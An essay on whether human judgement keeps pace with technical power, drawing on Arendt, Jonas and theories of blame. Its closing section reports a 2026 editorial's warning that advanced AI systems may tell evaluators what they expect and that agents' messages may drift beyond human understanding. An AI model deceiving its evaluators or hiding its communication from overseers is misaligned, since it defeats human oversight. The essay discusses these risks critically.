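# Whether human judgement can keep pace with technical power: philosophical accounts of technology and responsibility

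## What it means to say that power outruns judgement

Since the Second World War, philosophers have argued that people can now do more than they can understand, imagine, foresee or answer for. The argument has no single founder and no agreed name. Hannah Arendt (1958), in *The Human Condition*, considered the possibility that people would never be able to think and speak about things they could do. Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, described an "excess of our power to act over our power to foresee". Arendt was concerned with what people already do but cannot make sense of, while Jonas was concerned with consequences that have yet to arrive. Both concerns are usually pictured as a race in which human judgement trails technical power. This image is easy to accept but hard to test, because it does not specify what is trailing or whether it could ever catch up.

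### Technical capacity and judgement

Technical capacity is what people can do with tools, machines and organised knowledge, whether or not they should. Much of it belongs to no individual. Nobody can build a hydrogen bomb or run a national electricity grid alone, and Jonas accordingly thought that the power of the collective, rather than the individual, had changed.

Judgement is deciding what a particular situation calls for when no rule settles it. A doctor deciding whether a frail patient should have an operation needs judgement to see which guidelines fit the patient, and then whether this patient is an exception to them. Immanuel Kant defined judgement as the capacity to bring things under rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*. That capacity cannot itself consist of rules, because applying them would also require judgement. Arendt's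 later work on judging builds on Kant and deals with the harder case in which the accepted rules have themselves become doubtful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt*, she held that thinking loosens the grip of such rules and so prepares a person to judge the particular case without them.

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics because navigation is less exact. He is describing deliberation about means. A doctor, in his example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. On that reasoning, technical progress should leave fewer judgements to make about means, as satellite positioning has for a ship's captain working out where she is. But whether to build a weapon, or to lengthen human life by decades, is a question about ends, which a more exact technique does not answer. Arendt likewise thought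 that whether to use the new scientific powers of her day was a political question that scientific methods could not decide.

### Responsibility and the conditions for blame

In ordinary speech, "responsible" has two senses. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and open to blame, for what has happened. Forward-looking responsibility means having a duty to see that something goes well or stays safe. The engineer in charge of a dam has forward-looking responsibility for it as long as it stands. If it bursts, an inquiry will examine whether she is also responsible in the backward-looking sense.

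For forward-looking responsibility, van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, borrow an account from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. The responsible person must satisfy herself that some process is under way that will bring about the result, check on it from time to time, and step in if it no longer seems likely to succeed. She need not do the work herself, and she can fulfil her duty even if the result does not come about. Van de Poel and Sand add that people sometimes take on such a duty before they have much control over the matter, and then look for the control they need.

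Blame has stricter conditions, and philosophers usually name two: control over the act and knowledge of what one is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. Some philosophers count the knowledge as part of the control, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, but this changes how the conditions are classified more than who is to blame. Aristotle already recognised the lack of either as an excuse. His examples are a man carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to where he lands, and a man who lets off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked, not knowing what he was doing.

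Van de Poel and Sand use an everyday case of lost control to show that a person can owe an explanation or repair without being to blame. During a conversation, someone hits the other person in the face because of a seizure. The victim may fairly demand an explanation, which removes the blame once she has it. If she is badly hurt, the person who hit her still ought to help her and call a doctor as soon as he regains control of himself.

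The seizure takes away control in a fairly modest sense of the word. Van de Poel and Sand follow the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who require only that the act came from a mechanism that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. The person need not have been able to act otherwise. Control over an outcome, as opposed to a bodily movement, also requires that the outcome depend in the right way on what the person did, and this condition is hard to apply even in simple cases. In an example from Gunnar Björnsson, three people, each unaware of the others, pour a substance into a lake, and any two of the portions would be enough to poison it. None of the three could have saved the lake by holding back. Van de Poel and Sand are nevertheless inclined to call all three equally responsible, so they loosen the condition to require only that the person's act would make the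 difference in some possible scenario. They allow that this may be too loose. Industrial pollution often has the same structure, but with millions of contributors.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the role of knowledge in responsibility with the example of John, who presses a button on a wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had full control of his finger but did not know what he was doing with it, so at first sight nobody can blame him for the injury.

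However, ignorance can be a person's own fault. If John works at the gym and threw away the operating booklet unread, or never looked at the warning sign above the button, most philosophers would blame him. Aristotle mentions lawgivers who doubled the penalty for offences a man committed when drunk, since he could have avoided getting drunk. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning should go. Michael Zimmerman has argued that John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that this was wrong and might leave him dangerously ignorant, or if his ignorance of that resulted from an earlier fault he committed knowingly. On that view, many people who do harm unawares escape blame. Zimmerman's opponents point to the babysitter who forgets what an infant must not eat. She still seems blameworthy, even though what she had learned didn't come to mind.

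Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must have foreseen a harm to be responsible for it. Some hold that the person must have foreseen the very kind of harm that occurred, others only that somebody might get hurt. This matters for technology because the makers of a new chemical will seldom meet the strict standard but will often meet the loose one. *Gone with the Wind*, an article on contamination by genetically modified crops, considers a farmer whose crop later proves harmful. Because he knew so little when he planted it, it is difficult to judge whether he could have foreseen the harm, whether he did wrong, and how his act led to the damage. Philosophers separately dispute whether such cases leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame.

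### Why the worry took its modern form after 1945

People were uneasy about human cleverness long before nuclear weapons. Jonas begins with the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels, a little anxiously, at how humans net fish and wear away the Earth with the plough. But the chorus also calls the Earth deathless and unwearied. Jonas thought earlier ethics had assumed, without needing to say so, that nature would carry on even if people ruined a city.

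Before the atomic bomb, people could learn from even their worst errors of judgement, because someone survived them. After it, they could no longer rely on anyone surviving. Arendt dated the political beginning of the modern world to the first atomic explosions, and in 1958 she saw no reason to doubt that people could destroy all organic life on earth. She also worried about automation, but for a different reason. She expected it to empty the factories within a few decades, in a society that had come to understand itself through labour and no longer knew why it wanted to be free of it.

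Nobody orders the damage to nature that Jonas put at the front of his case in 1972. It builds up from acts that look innocent while they are small, until people are acting in a world quite unlike the one in which the process began. The people who decide to drop a bomb know at least roughly what they are doing, but climate change has many contributors, and as van de Poel and Sand observe, none of them can control the whole of it. Van de Poel and Sand call the general situation a paradox of control, because new technology gives people more command over their surroundings and also produces risks that they can hardly control.

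### Six versions of the claim

The claim that people "cannot keep pace" with their own power may mean at least six things, and the example of a nuclear strike is enough to distinguish them. The people who order and carry out the strike may be unable, as Arendt feared, to understand what they are doing, in the sense of putting it into words that they and their fellow citizens can discuss. Or they may understand it well enough but be unable to picture or mourn a hundred thousand deaths, a shortfall that the German philosopher Günther Anders put at the centre of his work. Jonas would ask about effects on later generations that nobody can predict.

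The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu focus on motives. In their view, people evolved to care for those near them, and may foresee the deaths of distant strangers without caring enough. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was concerned with speed. If machines detect an attack and prepare the reply, their operators may not have time to judge wisely. Martin Heidegger and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul doubted, in different ways, whether people in a technical civilisation still freely choose their ends. On Ellul's view especially, a weapon exists because someone was able to build it, and the reasons for having it come later.

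| What falls behind | Who holds this view | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Arendt | Think about what we are doing, and discuss it in public |
| Imagination and feeling | Anders | Exercise the imagination until it takes in more of what people make |
| Foresight | Jonas | Find out as much as possible, and hold back where ignorance remains |
| Moral character | Persson and Savulescu | Improve people's motives, by education and perhaps by biomedical means |
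| Reaction time | Wiener | Make sure of a machine's purpose before starting it |
| The power to choose ends | Heidegger, Ellul | Step back from technical ways of thinking; decline to do everything that is possible |

These remedies address different failings, and some of them conflict. A citizen who studied nuclear physics would understand more but not necessarily feel more, and extra time to decide does not help someone who does not care about the result. Persson and Savulescu are willing to consider drugs that would improve moral motives. Jonas, however, listed the control of behaviour by drugs and electrodes among the new powers that most need an ethics to govern them, so he would probably have counted their remedy as another instance of the problem.

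### Lag or limit

Each of the six shortfalls may be a lag or a limit. A lag is a shortfall that people can in principle make up with time, teaching, or better institutions and instruments. A limit is one that no effort will remove, because the human mind is not capable of more. For example, a fire brigade's lack of training for chemical fires is a lag, while a person's inability to hold ten thousand faces in mind at once is a limit.

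Arendt left open whether the gap was temporary or permanent. "We do not yet know whether this situation is final," she wrote of scientific truths that people could prove and apply but could no longer express in ordinary speech. Jonas held more firmly that knowledge ought to match the scale of action but cannot really do so, because the ability to predict falls behind the technical knowledge that gives people their power. He reasoned that the effects of technology accumulate and keep producing unprecedented situations, for which experience is no guide.

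The gap Jonas describes is not clearly a limit of the mind. Part of it lies between two bodies of knowledge, and a better science of prediction could narrow that part, even if new inventions kept widening it again. Such a lag might last indefinitely without being a limit of the mind. A limit on one mind also does not automatically bind a group. Aristotle remarked that people call in others on important questions because they distrust their own ability to decide.

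Whether people's ignorance was a lag or a limit also affects what they can answer for. If it was a lag, they could have found out more, or waited until they had, and blame may be as fair as it was for John and his booklet. If it was a limit, no inquiry would have helped, and ignorance of the particular harm remains an excuse. But people who know they have reached a limit can take that into account before deciding whether to go ahead. Jonas concluded that when nobody can know the ultimate effects of an action, the ignorance is itself a reason for restraint.

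## Arendt on deeds that can be neither foreseen nor undone

Jonas traced people's ignorance of the consequences of their actions to the scale and novelty of modern technology, whereas Arendt thought this ignorance had existed for as long as people had lived together. In *The Human Condition* she argued that nobody who acts among other people can know how the act will turn out or undo it afterwards, and that modern science had extended this condition to nature.

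### Labour, work and action

Arendt's argument depends on a distinction between labour, work and action. Labour is what people do to stay alive, such as growing and cooking food. It never ends, because people consume its products almost at once. Work produces things that last, such as tables, houses and tools. Shoes keep for years if nobody wears them, but bread goes stale even if nobody eats it. Arendt counted even farming as labour, because a field stays a field only while someone keeps tilling it.

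A carpenter has an image of a bed in mind before he starts making it, and he can use the same image to make another. The job has a definite beginning and a predictable end. If the bed is a failure, he can break it up, which is why Arendt called work reversible and the maker a master of his own doings.

Action, such as founding a city or calling a strike, goes on directly between people. Action is possible because people are alike enough to understand one another, yet no two are the same. Arendt called this condition plurality. Each birth also brings someone who can begin something nobody expected. By acting and speaking, people show who they are, which no list of their talents and failings can convey. An architect works when she designs a town hall and acts when she argues for it in the council.

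### Why nobody controls a deed

Unlike the wood a craftsman works with, people can respond to what is done to them, and each response is a new deed that affects further people. Arendt called action boundless for this reason, and she meant this of small families as well as large states, since a single word can change every relationship in a family. Tsao, in *Second Thoughts, New Beginnings*, reads her as saying that even the smallest act may shift a whole array of relationships, whether or not it gets the person what she wanted. Laws and borders offer some protection, but every new generation challenges them.

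Even when people keep their promises, the outcome of an action remains unpredictable. People cannot guarantee today who they will be tomorrow, and everyone around them is equally free to do something unexpected. Arendt remarked that an electronic computer could foretell the future if the only difficulty were working out the logical consequences of an act. But the meaning of a deed depends on a story that is still going on, and often only a historian can tell it, after the participants are dead. She traced the modern economy partly to the seizure of church and peasant land during the Reformation, which turned peasants into day labourers and settled property into capital, although nobody had intended this.

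People also cannot undo what they have done, because others have already begun to respond to it. A quarrel, for example, can continue after people forget who started it. Arendt wrote that a person who acts "never quite knows what he is doing" and becomes "guilty" of results he neither intended nor foresaw. Blame usually requires knowledge and control, so he would have a good excuse for many of those results. Her inverted commas around "guilty" suggest that she was not accusing him of a fault, though he still has to live with the outcome.

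One old response to all this is to keep out of public affairs, as some Stoics advised. Plato's response was to treat politics as a craft. His philosopher-king has the plan of the city in mind, as a sculptor has the statue, and the citizens carry it out. Arendt admitted that such rule can be mild and can bring stability, but she objected that it shuts citizens out of public life and reduces them to following orders. She also argued that a ruler who thinks like a craftsman will correct his mistakes like one, by destroying what he has made.

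### Forgiveness and promise

Arendt found only two remedies within action itself. Forgiving is her remedy for irreversibility, and promising is her remedy for unpredictability.

Arendt says that forgiving serves to "undo" past deeds, though not literally. If a man's careless remark gets a colleague fired, her forgiveness does not restore her job, but it can prevent revenge, which would prolong the aftermath. Revenge is predictable and keeps both sides tied to the original offence, whereas forgiveness comes unexpectedly and releases them both. Without it, Arendt thought, a person could do only one thing in life and would remain the victim of its consequences for ever, like the sorcerer's apprentice who does not know the words that break the spell. She credited Jesus with discovering the role of forgiveness in human affairs, and took the discovery in a secular sense. Forgiveness applies to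 the harm that people do unknowingly every day. Deliberate crimes call for punishment, which can also bring a matter to an end, but she believed that some evil lies beyond both punishment and forgiveness.

Promises settle a few things about the future, for example that one state will not attack another or that a lender will be repaid, and leave the rest as uncertain as before. Arendt warned that when people try to fix the whole future by agreement, their promises lose their binding force.

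Arendt thinks both remedies, forgiveness and promising, depend on other people. Nobody can forgive himself, because forgiveness is for the sake of the person who did the deed, and he cannot see himself as others see him. A promise he makes only to himself does not bind him.

### Acting into nature

For most of history, people took materials from nature or imitated its processes. Arendt thought that even the steam engine was the same in principle as the old use of wind and water, and that the real novelty was its use of coal. With electricity, and then with nuclear physics, people began to set off natural processes that would never have happened without human action. She called this acting into nature. It began harmlessly enough with the scientific experiment, in which researchers set the conditions and provoked a result instead of only observing nature.

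Arendt's earlier essay *History and Immortality* (1957) had described the idea of process as common to the modern understanding of history and of nature. In *The Human Condition*, she explained that people can conceive of nature as a set of processes because they know from their own lives what it is to start one. She concluded that modern physics depended more on the ability to act than on the ability to reason or contemplate. As evidence she cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who had told a newspaper that basic research was what he was doing when he did not know what he was doing.

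Nuclear fission is a good example of what she meant. A neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus into two lighter nuclei, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus. In a bomb the reaction multiplies within about a millionth of a second, while in a reactor operators hold it steady with rods that absorb neutrons. A natural deposit at Oklo, in Gabon, sustained such a reaction about two billion years ago, though scientists did not discover this until 1972. Natural uranium now contains too little uranium-235 for the reaction to happen there again. The fission in today's reactors and bombs would not have begun without people.

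Arendt thought it very dangerous to use the capacity for action anywhere except among people, because forgiveness and promises can affect only what people do. Operators can stop the chain reaction in a reactor within seconds by dropping in the rods, but they cannot switch off the radioactivity of its products. Caesium-137, which accidents and weapons tests have scattered over farmland, takes about thirty years to lose half its radioactivity. Plutonium-239, which forms in the same fuel, takes about 24,000. If a careless operator causes an accident, the neighbours may forgive him, and that may change what people do next. But neither forgiveness nor a promise changes how fast the caesium decays.

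Promises, unlike forgiveness, can still restrain people before they start such processes. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed by treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The treaty could not remove the strontium-90 already in the soil and in children's bones, but it prevented the release of a good deal more. A promise made in time is therefore more useful here than Arendt's short passage on the subject implies.

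Arendt's claim that scientists have carried human unpredictability into nature is less convincing than her claim about irreversibility. Physicists know the half-life of caesium well. They may not know where the wind will take it or how much will get into milk, but measurement reduces that uncertainty. The uncertainty Arendt found in human affairs is different because it comes from people's freedom. Irreversible effects are enough on their own to cause the difficulty, and Jonas later put them near the centre of his ethics.

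### When the means outgrow the end

In a workshop, the wish for a table justifies felling the tree and determines which tools the carpenter needs and when he can stop. People often talk about politics in the same way, as when they say that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Arendt thought that talking this way had murderous consequences. In her view, it did not help to add that some means are forbidden, because an end is by definition what justifies the means. This argument is too quick, because a carpenter who badly wants a table can refuse to cut down his neighbour's pear tree without misunderstanding what an end is.

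Arendt (1969) made a better argument about prediction in *On Violence*. People cannot reliably predict how their actions will end, so the means they use generally matter more to the future than their goals. A government that bombs a city to secure a lasting peace can be sure it will cause destruction, but it cannot be sure that peace will follow. She added that chance plays a larger part on the battlefield than anywhere else in human affairs. Strategists' scenarios do not remove it, because a forecast only extends present routines and holds only as long as nobody acts and nothing unexpected happens.

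Violence also needs implements, so it changes with technology more than other kinds of conduct do. Arendt argued that by the late 1960s weapons had become so destructive that no political goal could match them or justify their use in war. The superpowers now aimed at deterrence rather than victory, and could defend the arms race only by saying that more deterrence was the best guarantee of peace. The people who had spent their careers perfecting the means of war had made war almost useless for achieving anything. Anders went further and denied that the bomb was a means at all.

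A defender of deterrence will say that the weapons serve a political goal, preventing war, without being used. This does not refute Arendt's claim, which is about their use. But a threat that nobody would ever carry out is unlikely to deter anyone for long, so deterrence relies on the possibility of doing something that, if she is right, no goal could justify.

She saw the same danger in violence on a much smaller scale. Even when people use violence for limited, short-term goals, she wrote in The New York Review of Books, the means may overwhelm the end. The fuller text on the quotation site WIST (2021) adds her view that the most likely result of practising violence is a more violent world. She did not reject it altogether, however. The philosopher Richard Bernstein, in *Violence*, quotes her as saying that its justification becomes less plausible the further off its intended end lies,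 and that nobody questions violence in self-defence. He disputes the remark about self-defence and complains that she never worked out when killing is justified. Her rule about distance is still useful because it counts against any plan to accept definite harm now for a benefit several decades away.

### How much of technology behaves like action

Some very large pieces of technology can still be undone. Between 2011 and 2014, engineers removed two dams on the Elwha River in Washington State that had kept salmon out of most of the river for about a century, and the fish have begun to return. This fits Arendt's account of fabrication, since the makers' successors destroyed a product they no longer wanted. But removing the dams did not give the Lower Elwha Klallam people back the century of fishing they had lost. Even the carpenter's bed is less reversible than Arendt allowed, because destroying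 it does not restore the tree.

Arendt's distinction between using natural forces and starting new natural processes does not separate reversible technology from irreversible technology. She put the steam engine on the harmless side, but the carbon dioxide from burning coal will keep warming the earth for centuries. Electricity falls on the other side, even though a current stops when someone opens a switch. An effect is hard to undo when it persists, spreads or multiplies, and the effects of both fire and fission can do all three.

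What people do with a machine is usually harder to undo than the machine is to dismantle. People can scrap a car, but they cannot get rid of the suburbs, jobs and habits that have grown up around cars as easily. Nor can they deliberately unlearn how to build a bomb. Arendt found some element of action in every human activity. That element is large when people put a new machine into general use, because everyone who encounters it may respond in a way its makers did not expect. Her account therefore fits the social effects of most large technologies, including those that engineers could dismantle in a year, but the physical effects of only some.

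### Whether an AI system can act

Arendt wrote in 1958, when robots did not talk, that without speech there would be no acting people, only "performing robots" whose achievements would make no sense to anyone. Ohly (2024), in *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?*, argues that a machine which produces speech still does not act, although he fears that such machines may crowd people out of public debate. He says that whatever seems new in a language model's output results from its training data and program, and that the model cannot come to share an opinion with others. When he wrote, ChatGPT answered requests for its position by summarising opposing ones. A model called Delphi sharply preferred one side, but he attributes this to calculation, because Delphi had not negotiated with anyone.

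The remark about ChatGPT describes how one product behaved and may not hold for the next. The argument from causes is also risky, because human opinions have causes too. Ohly replies that a child is distinct from other people before upbringing shapes it, and that no causal process can produce this kind of individuality. He presents this as a point of logic, but anyone who thinks people are wholly part of nature will want an argument for it.

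Ohly's argument is stronger when he draws on Arendt's distinction between who somebody is and what somebody is. A single language model serves many users at once and develops a different profile with each, so on his account it differs from itself and not from others. He also thinks that models talking to one another would not form a society of their own, because a model processes input the same way whether it comes from another machine or from itself, and only human onlookers see separate individuals there. The point about many profiles would not apply to a system that kept one memory and one history across all its dealings, but that alone would not show that the system was somebody.

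Arendt's own account allows for something less than full action. She thought scientists could still act, "at least in the sense of the releasing of processes", but that their work on nature did not reveal who they were, partly because they treated the earth as if they stood outside it. An AI system that places orders or publishes articles may release processes in this reduced sense, and the people it affects will respond as unpredictably as they would to anyone. But Arendt held that people forgive a deed for the sake of whoever did it, and that a promise needs someone who will still be there to keep it. If Ohly is right that a language model is nobody in particular, only the people who build and use it can make promises about what it will do or ask forgiveness for what it has done.

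## Arendt on the earth and on doing what we cannot understand

Arendt thought that scientists had learned to treat the earth as though they stood outside it. She opened *The Human Condition* with the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union put into orbit in October 1957. She considered no event more important, not even the splitting of the atom, but she was surprised by the way people welcomed it, which showed how many others wished to be outside the earth too. A respected American newspaper greeted it with relief as the first "step toward escape from men's imprisonment to the earth". Twenty years earlier, an inscription on the tombstone of a Russian scientist, evidently the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, had said that mankind would not stay bound to the earth for ever.

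According to Arendt, nobody had ever thought of the earth as a prison for the body, though Christians had called the earth a vale of tears and philosophers had called the body a prison. She called the earth "the very quintessence of the human condition". It may be the only place in the universe where people can move and breathe without effort or equipment. People make their houses and tools, but they did not make life, which they share with every other organism. Arendt suspected that the wish to escape the human condition also lay behind attempts to create life in a test tube, to breed superior people from frozen germ cells, and to extend life far beyond a hundred years. In each case, people would replace the existence they were given with one they had made.

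Arendt's suspicion of replacing what is given with what is made covers too much. A diabetic who injects insulin does this too, but is hardly rebelling against the earth. Arendt gave no rule for distinguishing such cases from rebellion. She said that her book would not answer such questions and that many people had to settle them together in practical politics.

### Why experts cannot decide

Arendt had no doubt that scientists would one day be able to remake human beings. She regarded the decision whether to do so as political, and did not want to leave it to professional scientists or professional politicians. She argued that people who live together make sense of what they do only by talking about it with one another. Mathematical symbols began as abbreviations for spoken sentences, but modern physics contains statements in symbols that nobody can turn back into sentences. A physicist's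 special competence therefore lies where speech no longer works, and it gives him no special authority over what people should do. Arendt thought this objection more important than the more common complaints about the atomic scientists, that they had lacked the character to refuse to build the bomb or had been naive to expect a say in its use.

She returned to the subject in *The Conquest of Space and the Stature of Man* (1963), which The New Atlantis reprinted in 2007. She now said that scientists belong in the debate as fellow citizens, and that their voices have more authority only because they are better informed. Nobody can prove the answers in this debate true or false, and their validity is more like that of an agreement. Reactor engineers, for example, can tell a town how likely a leak is, but they cannot calculate how much risk the townspeople should accept.

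Arendt's essay separates the scientist from the citizen more sharply than the historical evidence supports. She wrote that physicists split the atom without hesitation as soon as they knew how, although they realised how destructive the result might be. But Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in 1938 while looking for something else, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had to work out what had happened. Within months the physicist Leo Szilard, worried because he understood the physics, was asking colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions secret. In *Thumos in Space*, a reply that The New Atlantis printed with the essay, Charles Rubin (2007) objects that a scientist in a free country is essentially, not just accidentally, a citizen. He also faults Arendt for ignoring the Cold War. If rivalry with the Soviet Union drove the American space programme, a general wish to escape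 the earth explains less of it than she supposed.

### Standing outside the earth

Archimedes is supposed to have said that he could move the earth if he had a firm place to stand. Arendt called any such place outside the earth an Archimedean point, and she called treating the earth as if we stood there "earth alienation". Copernicus had imagined himself standing in the sun and looking out over the planets. In 1610, Galileo reported his telescope observations, including four moons that circled Jupiter rather than the earth. For Arendt, the telescope showed that Copernicus's viewpoint was more than an image, because people could reason from a place they had never occupied and then use what they learned to act on the earth.

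Newton's law of gravitation is her main example of such reasoning. Any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant. An apple near the ground accelerates downwards at about 9.8 metres per second squared. The moon is about sixty times as far from the earth's centre as the apple is, so the earth's pull should accelerate it 60², or 3,600, times less, at about 0.0027 metres per second squared. Astronomers get the same figure from the size and period of the moon's orbit. The earth has no special place in the equation, where it is only one more mass. Einstein went further and imagined an observer floating freely in space, who may take the sun or the earth as his point of reference, whichever is more convenient.

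For three centuries scientists mostly used this standpoint to look at nature. Arendt thought that in her own time they had begun to bring cosmic processes down to earth. The hydrogen bomb is the extreme case of what she called acting into nature. In the sun's core, hydrogen nuclei fuse into helium at about fifteen million degrees. No natural process on earth produces such conditions, but in the bomb a fission explosion compresses and heats hydrogen isotopes until they fuse.

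She was also afraid that people would take the same distant view of themselves. Borrowing a comparison from the physicist Werner Heisenberg, she wrote that from far enough away, a motorist and his car look like a snail and its shell. Technology then seems to be a biological process that the species is undergoing rather than something people decide to do, and an observer could study human activity with the methods he uses on rats. If people ever came to see themselves entirely in this way, she wrote, they would destroy the stature of man, not merely lower it.

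Rita Koganzon, whose reply appeared beside Rubin's, takes Arendt to mean that the view from space is incomplete rather than false. This is the more defensible reading. An epidemiologist has to treat the people of a city as numbers to predict an outbreak, but she also has to persuade them to stay at home, which requires talking to them.

Looking at the earth from outside has made some people fonder of it. Rubin quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who saw in a photograph taken from four billion miles away a reason to cherish "the only home we've ever known". But Rubin thinks viewers project their own hopes onto an abstract planet with no visible human trace. Arendt had allowed for something close to Sagan's response. She wrote that once space travellers had met their limits, people might return to a view of the world centred on the earth as the home of mortal beings. In 1963 she thought this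 was unlikely.

### What physicists can prove but cannot say

Arendt's main evidence that people can do what they do not understand came from physics. When physicists fire electrons one at a time at a barrier with two slits, the hits on a screen behind it gradually form stripes, as overlapping waves would. Quantum theory predicts the stripes very accurately, but physicists still disagree about what, if anything, they can say each electron did at the slits. Arendt quoted Erwin Schrödinger, one of the theory's founders, who wrote of the new universe that "however we think it, it is wrong". He thought our pictures of it were less meaningless than a triangular circle but much more meaningless than a winged lion.

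In 1929 Max Planck said that physicists must translate their mathematical results back into the language of the senses if the results were to be of any use. Arendt pointed out that events had proved him wrong. The translation became harder, yet technicians, whom the physicists looked down on as "plumbers", built a whole technology on the results. This alarmed her more than the paradoxes did. If people had to put a theory into words before using it, the need to understand it would at least slow them down. But they don't have to, and she thought it quite likely that they would blow up the planet with theories that nobody could express in ordinary speech.

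Niels Bohr expected that physicists would eventually widen their concepts until the paradoxes disappeared. Arendt left this possibility open in 1958, but by 1963 she expected the paradoxes to remain. She reasoned that human concepts come ultimately from sense experience, that even the words for thinking are metaphors drawn from the senses, and that the brain is as earthbound as the rest of the body. If she was right, human understanding will never fully catch up with physics. But the origin of a concept does not determine how far people can extend it. Children learn numbers by counting on their fingers, and starting from such numbers, mathematicians have proved that some infinities are larger than others.

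### Brain power, comprehension and the "red herring"

Arendt was not troubled that machines could do some mental work better than people. She classed the intelligence required for chess and measured by IQ tests as brain power, which a machine can replace much as an engine replaces muscle. Comprehension needs brain power but does not follow automatically from it. An accountant may correctly calculate what a company will save by closing a factory without comprehending what the closure will mean for the town.

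Arendt was troubled by the physicist George Gamow's remark that computers could do "what a human brain cannot comprehend". If he was right, the difficulty that physicists had met in their theories had reached everyday life. People would be living among machines that they had designed and built but could not comprehend.

In the same passage she rejected as a "red herring" the common idea that social science, or politics, lags behind natural science and technology. The main problem, she thought, was that people could successfully do what they could not comprehend or put into everyday language. The public would not solve this problem by catching up with the scientists, because, Arendt argued, a scientist leaves part of his own understanding behind when he enters the laboratory and begins to communicate in mathematics. She had also remarked in the prologue that the public was not slow, since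 readers of science fiction had dreamed of leaving the earth decades before anyone could build the rocket.

Arendt identified a second problem, but she did not show that the first one is a distraction. A general may fully understand a weapon and still use it in a bad cause, and his country's institutions may be too weak to stop him. Those who think human morality has fallen behind human power worry mainly about people like him.

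### Whether mastery is understanding

John Gilmore sent Arendt a sharply critical letter about the essay, which she quoted in her notes. He argued that a computer program seems intelligent only to people who do not know how it works. His example was a program by Alex Bernstein that played better checkers than Bernstein himself, and he credited Bernstein, not the machine. Gilmore seems to have confused two IBM programmers, since Bernstein's program played chess and Arthur Samuel wrote the checkers program that learned to beat its author. Arendt admitted that Gamow had misled her, and she changed her text to say only what would follow if Gamow's remark "should be true".

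Gilmore's argument concerns who deserves the credit, not whether anyone understands what the machine is doing. Samuel's program adjusted how much weight it gave to different features of the board as it gained experience. Samuel knew how it learned, but he could not have predicted its moves.

Gilmore and another critic, Denver Lindley, also complained that Arendt trusted famous physicists on the philosophical meaning of their work, about which they had no special authority. She accepted the point but found it hard to believe that Planck, Einstein, Bohr, Schrödinger and Heisenberg had all misunderstood themselves. Yet these men disagreed with one another. By her own account, Bohr was no longer frightened by the loss of strict causality, which Einstein refused to accept.

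A more basic objection is that people who have mastered the mathematics do understand the world it describes. Richard Feynman reported that Paul Dirac claimed to understand an equation when he could tell what its solutions would be like without solving it. Physicists routinely meet this standard in quantum theory. They know, for example, that moving the two slits closer together spreads the stripes further apart. Arendt nearly conceded the point in *The Human Condition* when she credited modern algebra with letting people "grasp in symbols" what had seemed beyond the minds of mortals.

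Arendt also thought that finding mathematical order in nature proved little because, as Leibniz had remarked, one can always find a curve that passes through dots thrown at random on a page. But such a curve will not usually predict where the next dot will land. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within one degree of where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated it must be. A theory that allows such predictions gives people more than a pattern of their own making.

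Arendt could better reply that only a few specialists have Dirac's kind of understanding, while citizens need one they can share. But citizens do not need quantum theory to discuss nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s, volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth so that scientists could measure the strontium-90 from weapons tests, and parents could see why it mattered without any equations. Arendt was too quick to infer that people who cannot put the theory into words cannot talk about what they do with it. Her worry is most serious where even the specialists cannot predict what a technology will do before trying it.

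### The *Science* editorial on keeping AI intelligible

Some AI systems are technologies of this kind. In a 2026 *Science* editorial, *A Narrowing Window to Understand AI*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warn that people may come to depend on systems that they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, 2026).

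TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* describes their reasons. AI systems now help design and refine other AI systems in repeated cycles, so performance may improve while people know less about what produces it. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, also communicate with one another, and their messages may drift away from any language people can follow. Agents that stay with the same person for a long time may learn her fears and her need to belong, while she understands less and less about the agents.

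Horvitz and West want people to understand systems well enough to oversee them and catch risks early, though they do not expect anyone to understand every parameter (a number set inside a system by training). They suggest that a system which contributes to its own development should also produce explanations for people to examine. They also warn that advanced systems may come to give evaluators the answers the evaluators expect. The explanations could be answers of this kind.

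Much of this restates Arendt's problem. People succeed in doing what they cannot comprehend, and those who have to live with the work no longer share its language. But Horvitz and West think that sustained effort can keep AI intelligible, so the image of a narrowing window is closer to the lag she dismissed than to the permanent limit she feared. They also ask for less than she did, because an understanding good enough for technical overseers might still be one that citizens could not discuss. Pettersen proposes a standard that citizens could use, by which a system is intelligible if people can find out, among other things, what its assessment is based on, how uncertain it is, and who is responsible if it does harm.

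This ignorance also differs from that of physicists, who cannot picture an electron but can predict the results of their experiments extremely well. Engineers can read every number in a neural network, yet they often cannot tell what it will do with a new input until they run it. They therefore fail Dirac's test, and the best reply to Arendt about physics does not work for neural networks. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* describes how researchers now train such networks on recordings of brain activity, and warns that they may understand neither the brain nor their model of it.

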